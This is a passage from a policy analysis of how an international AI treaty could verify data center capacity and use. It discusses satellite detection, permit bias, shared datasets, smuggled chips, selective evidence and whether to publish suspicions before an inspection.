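Cooling needs are a physical reason for a limit somewhere near that size. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it usually needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel.

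A treaty with a lower limit would therefore make the search much harder. If the method found only half the data centers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of other sites, it would produce five correct flags and 199 false alarms. Hiding sites would reduce detection further. Koopmanschap and Barten think determined states might conceal even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

### Countries that publish permits are easier to see

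Suppose two rival countries each have 50 large data centers. Outside groups find 40 sites in the first country, which publishes permits, and only 15 in the second, which does not. A delegate comparing the lists could claim that the first country has nearly three times as much capacity. An inquiry that took its leads from the lists would also spend most of its time on the more open country, which would give governments a reason to stop publishing permits.

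The safeguard is to require the same declaration from every member and use outside information to test it. IAEA safeguards work this way and are the main precedent. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, inspecting a facility during construction to confirm that its design matches the declaration. These inspections would matter most in countries without public permits. Any published count should also come with an estimate of how many sites it misses in each country.

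Declarations work only if states make them, and fewer than half of the Mine Ban Treaty members that owed a report in 2025 had submitted one.

### Many reports may rest on one dataset

Much of the public research on data centers draws on Epoch AI's data. The Federation of American Scientists study used Epoch AI's annotated images, and Koopmanschap and Barten used its chip totals. A government that cited Epoch AI and both of these studies would seem to have three independent sources, but an error in Epoch AI's data could affect all three.

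Old figures can also make sources appear to disagree when they do not. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, cite Epoch AI's original coverage figure of 15 percent, not its later figure of 44 percent. A delegate would be mistaken to present the two figures as the results of rival studies.

A fact-finding body should trace every number to the images, permits or sales records behind it, and count each one only once. OHCHR's guidance for commissions of inquiry is a good precedent because it calls for agreement between independent sources. If an accusation depends on one dataset, the body should also commission a new estimate from people who have not seen the original estimate.

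### Capacity does not show prohibited use

Most proposed limits concern what chips do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. A data center with 100,000 H100e, working at half its peak 8-bit speed, would reach that total in

10^24 / (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 10,100 seconds

or a little under three hours. It could break the rule in an afternoon and spend the rest of the year answering customers' questions. An exact measurement of its capacity would show that it was able to break the rule, which is equally true of every other large data center.

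The same calculation explains why the draft treaty addresses groups of only 16 chips. Sixteen H100 equivalents would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

Even a rule on capacity can cause confusion if it uses the wrong unit. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so a 100 MW limit would allow more computing every year. If the treaty limited computing speed instead, investigators could not establish a breach from a power estimate without knowing which chips the facility used.

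When open sources show only capacity, investigators should report only that and say what access they would need to establish its use. The IAEA took this approach to activity at Iran's bombed enrichment sites. In an AI dispute, evidence of use would have to come from inspectors, monitoring devices or staff.

### Smuggled chips are not a treaty breach

A Chinese company that buys a smuggled Nvidia chip may be taking part in a crime under American export controls, but those controls are national law, and China has not promised the United States that it will enforce them. If the two countries later signed an AI treaty, China could declare the smuggled chips and use them only for permitted work. China would then be complying with the treaty, even though the chips had left the United States or its partners illegally.

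A state could also break an AI treaty with chips it had made itself or bought under license. According to AsiaOne, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under license in November 2026. Investigators who looked only for smuggling would miss a prohibited training run on licensed H200s.

Smuggling evidence is still relevant to a treaty that requires members to declare their chips. If a country's declared total were too low to include the hundreds of thousands of H100e that smugglers may have brought in, other members would have good reason to ask about the difference. Estimates of smuggling vary too widely to prove how many chips were missing from the declaration.

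A treaty body should name the obligation at stake before it assesses any evidence, to keep the two issues apart. The MH17 rulings are a good precedent. The ICAO Council ruled on the attack under its own treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights dealt with Russia's failure to investigate. An AI body could likewise refer evidence of smuggling to national authorities and rule only on whether the agreement was breached.

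### Rivals and funders may supply selective material

The United States has strong reasons to look for Chinese violations and far less reason to publicize those of American companies. China's incentives are the reverse. The evidence as a whole could therefore be distorted even if every image is genuine, as with the intelligence that governments give the IAEA.

Companies may do the same to competitors, and funders can influence which countries a research group studies. The Federation of American Scientists study discloses that a fellowship run by GovAI, an AI governance research group, paid for it. Disclosure lets readers look for bias, but it doesn't show which sites went unexamined for lack of money.

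The best precedent for a safeguard is the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, which shared its material with both sides in the Rohingya case. An AI body could do the same, and could search both countries equally, using images it bought itself. It should also ask anyone who supplies evidence which other sites they examined and what they found there.

Baker and colleagues expect an accused state to trust a third-party investigator more readily than a rival state, which might use inspections to steal secrets. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. As one compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. This might ease fears about the interviews, but the office would still choose whom to investigate.

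### Whether to publish before an inspection

Public tracking matters most to governments that have no spy satellites. The draft treaty would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council and give special support to their own efforts to verify compliance. Other members would have to rely heavily on what those two chose to tell them. Either might exaggerate the other's violations, or both might keep quiet about a violation to protect a trade deal.

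A smaller state could check some of their claims at modest cost. The Federation of American Scientists study puts the price of a recent, sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Photographing 100 data centers every three months at $3,000 per image would cost $1.2 million a year, which several countries could share, plus analysts' salaries. The images could expose a false claim that construction had stopped, but they would not show what the chips were doing. In Memphis, residents used aerial pictures to challenge xAI over its gas turbines.

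Publishing a suspicion can make an inspection less likely. A government that receives a private question can admit a mistake, correct a declaration or invite a visit without much embarrassment. Once a group has publicly accused it, the government will usually deny the accusation, and letting inspectors in can then look like giving way to pressure. If it refuses, its rival may treat the refusal as proof of guilt. Meanwhile, the operator has time to move the chips. In the search example, a group that published all 49 flagged sites would make about 40 false accusations.

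Publishing the tracking method also shows violators what to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to open some details of a verification system to public testing and keep others secret. Outside researchers can't easily follow that advice, because readers have no reason to believe an estimate if they can't see how it was made.

The argument against publication is convincing for suspected secret sites but weak for declared ones, because a public image of a declared data center accuses nobody of hiding it. For suspected sites, a group should send its evidence to the treaty body first and publish after a fixed period, whether or not the state has answered. The deadline would prevent the body from suppressing an awkward case. The group of governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea already contacts the countries named in its reports before publishing. The Mine Ban Treaty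 gives an accused state 28 days to reply to a request for clarification. That is long enough to empty a building, so an AI treaty would need a shorter period or a right to immediate inspection.

Researchers who found a suspicious data center in the United States or China today would have no treaty body to send the evidence to. They could give it to a rival government, ask the operator about it, or publish it.
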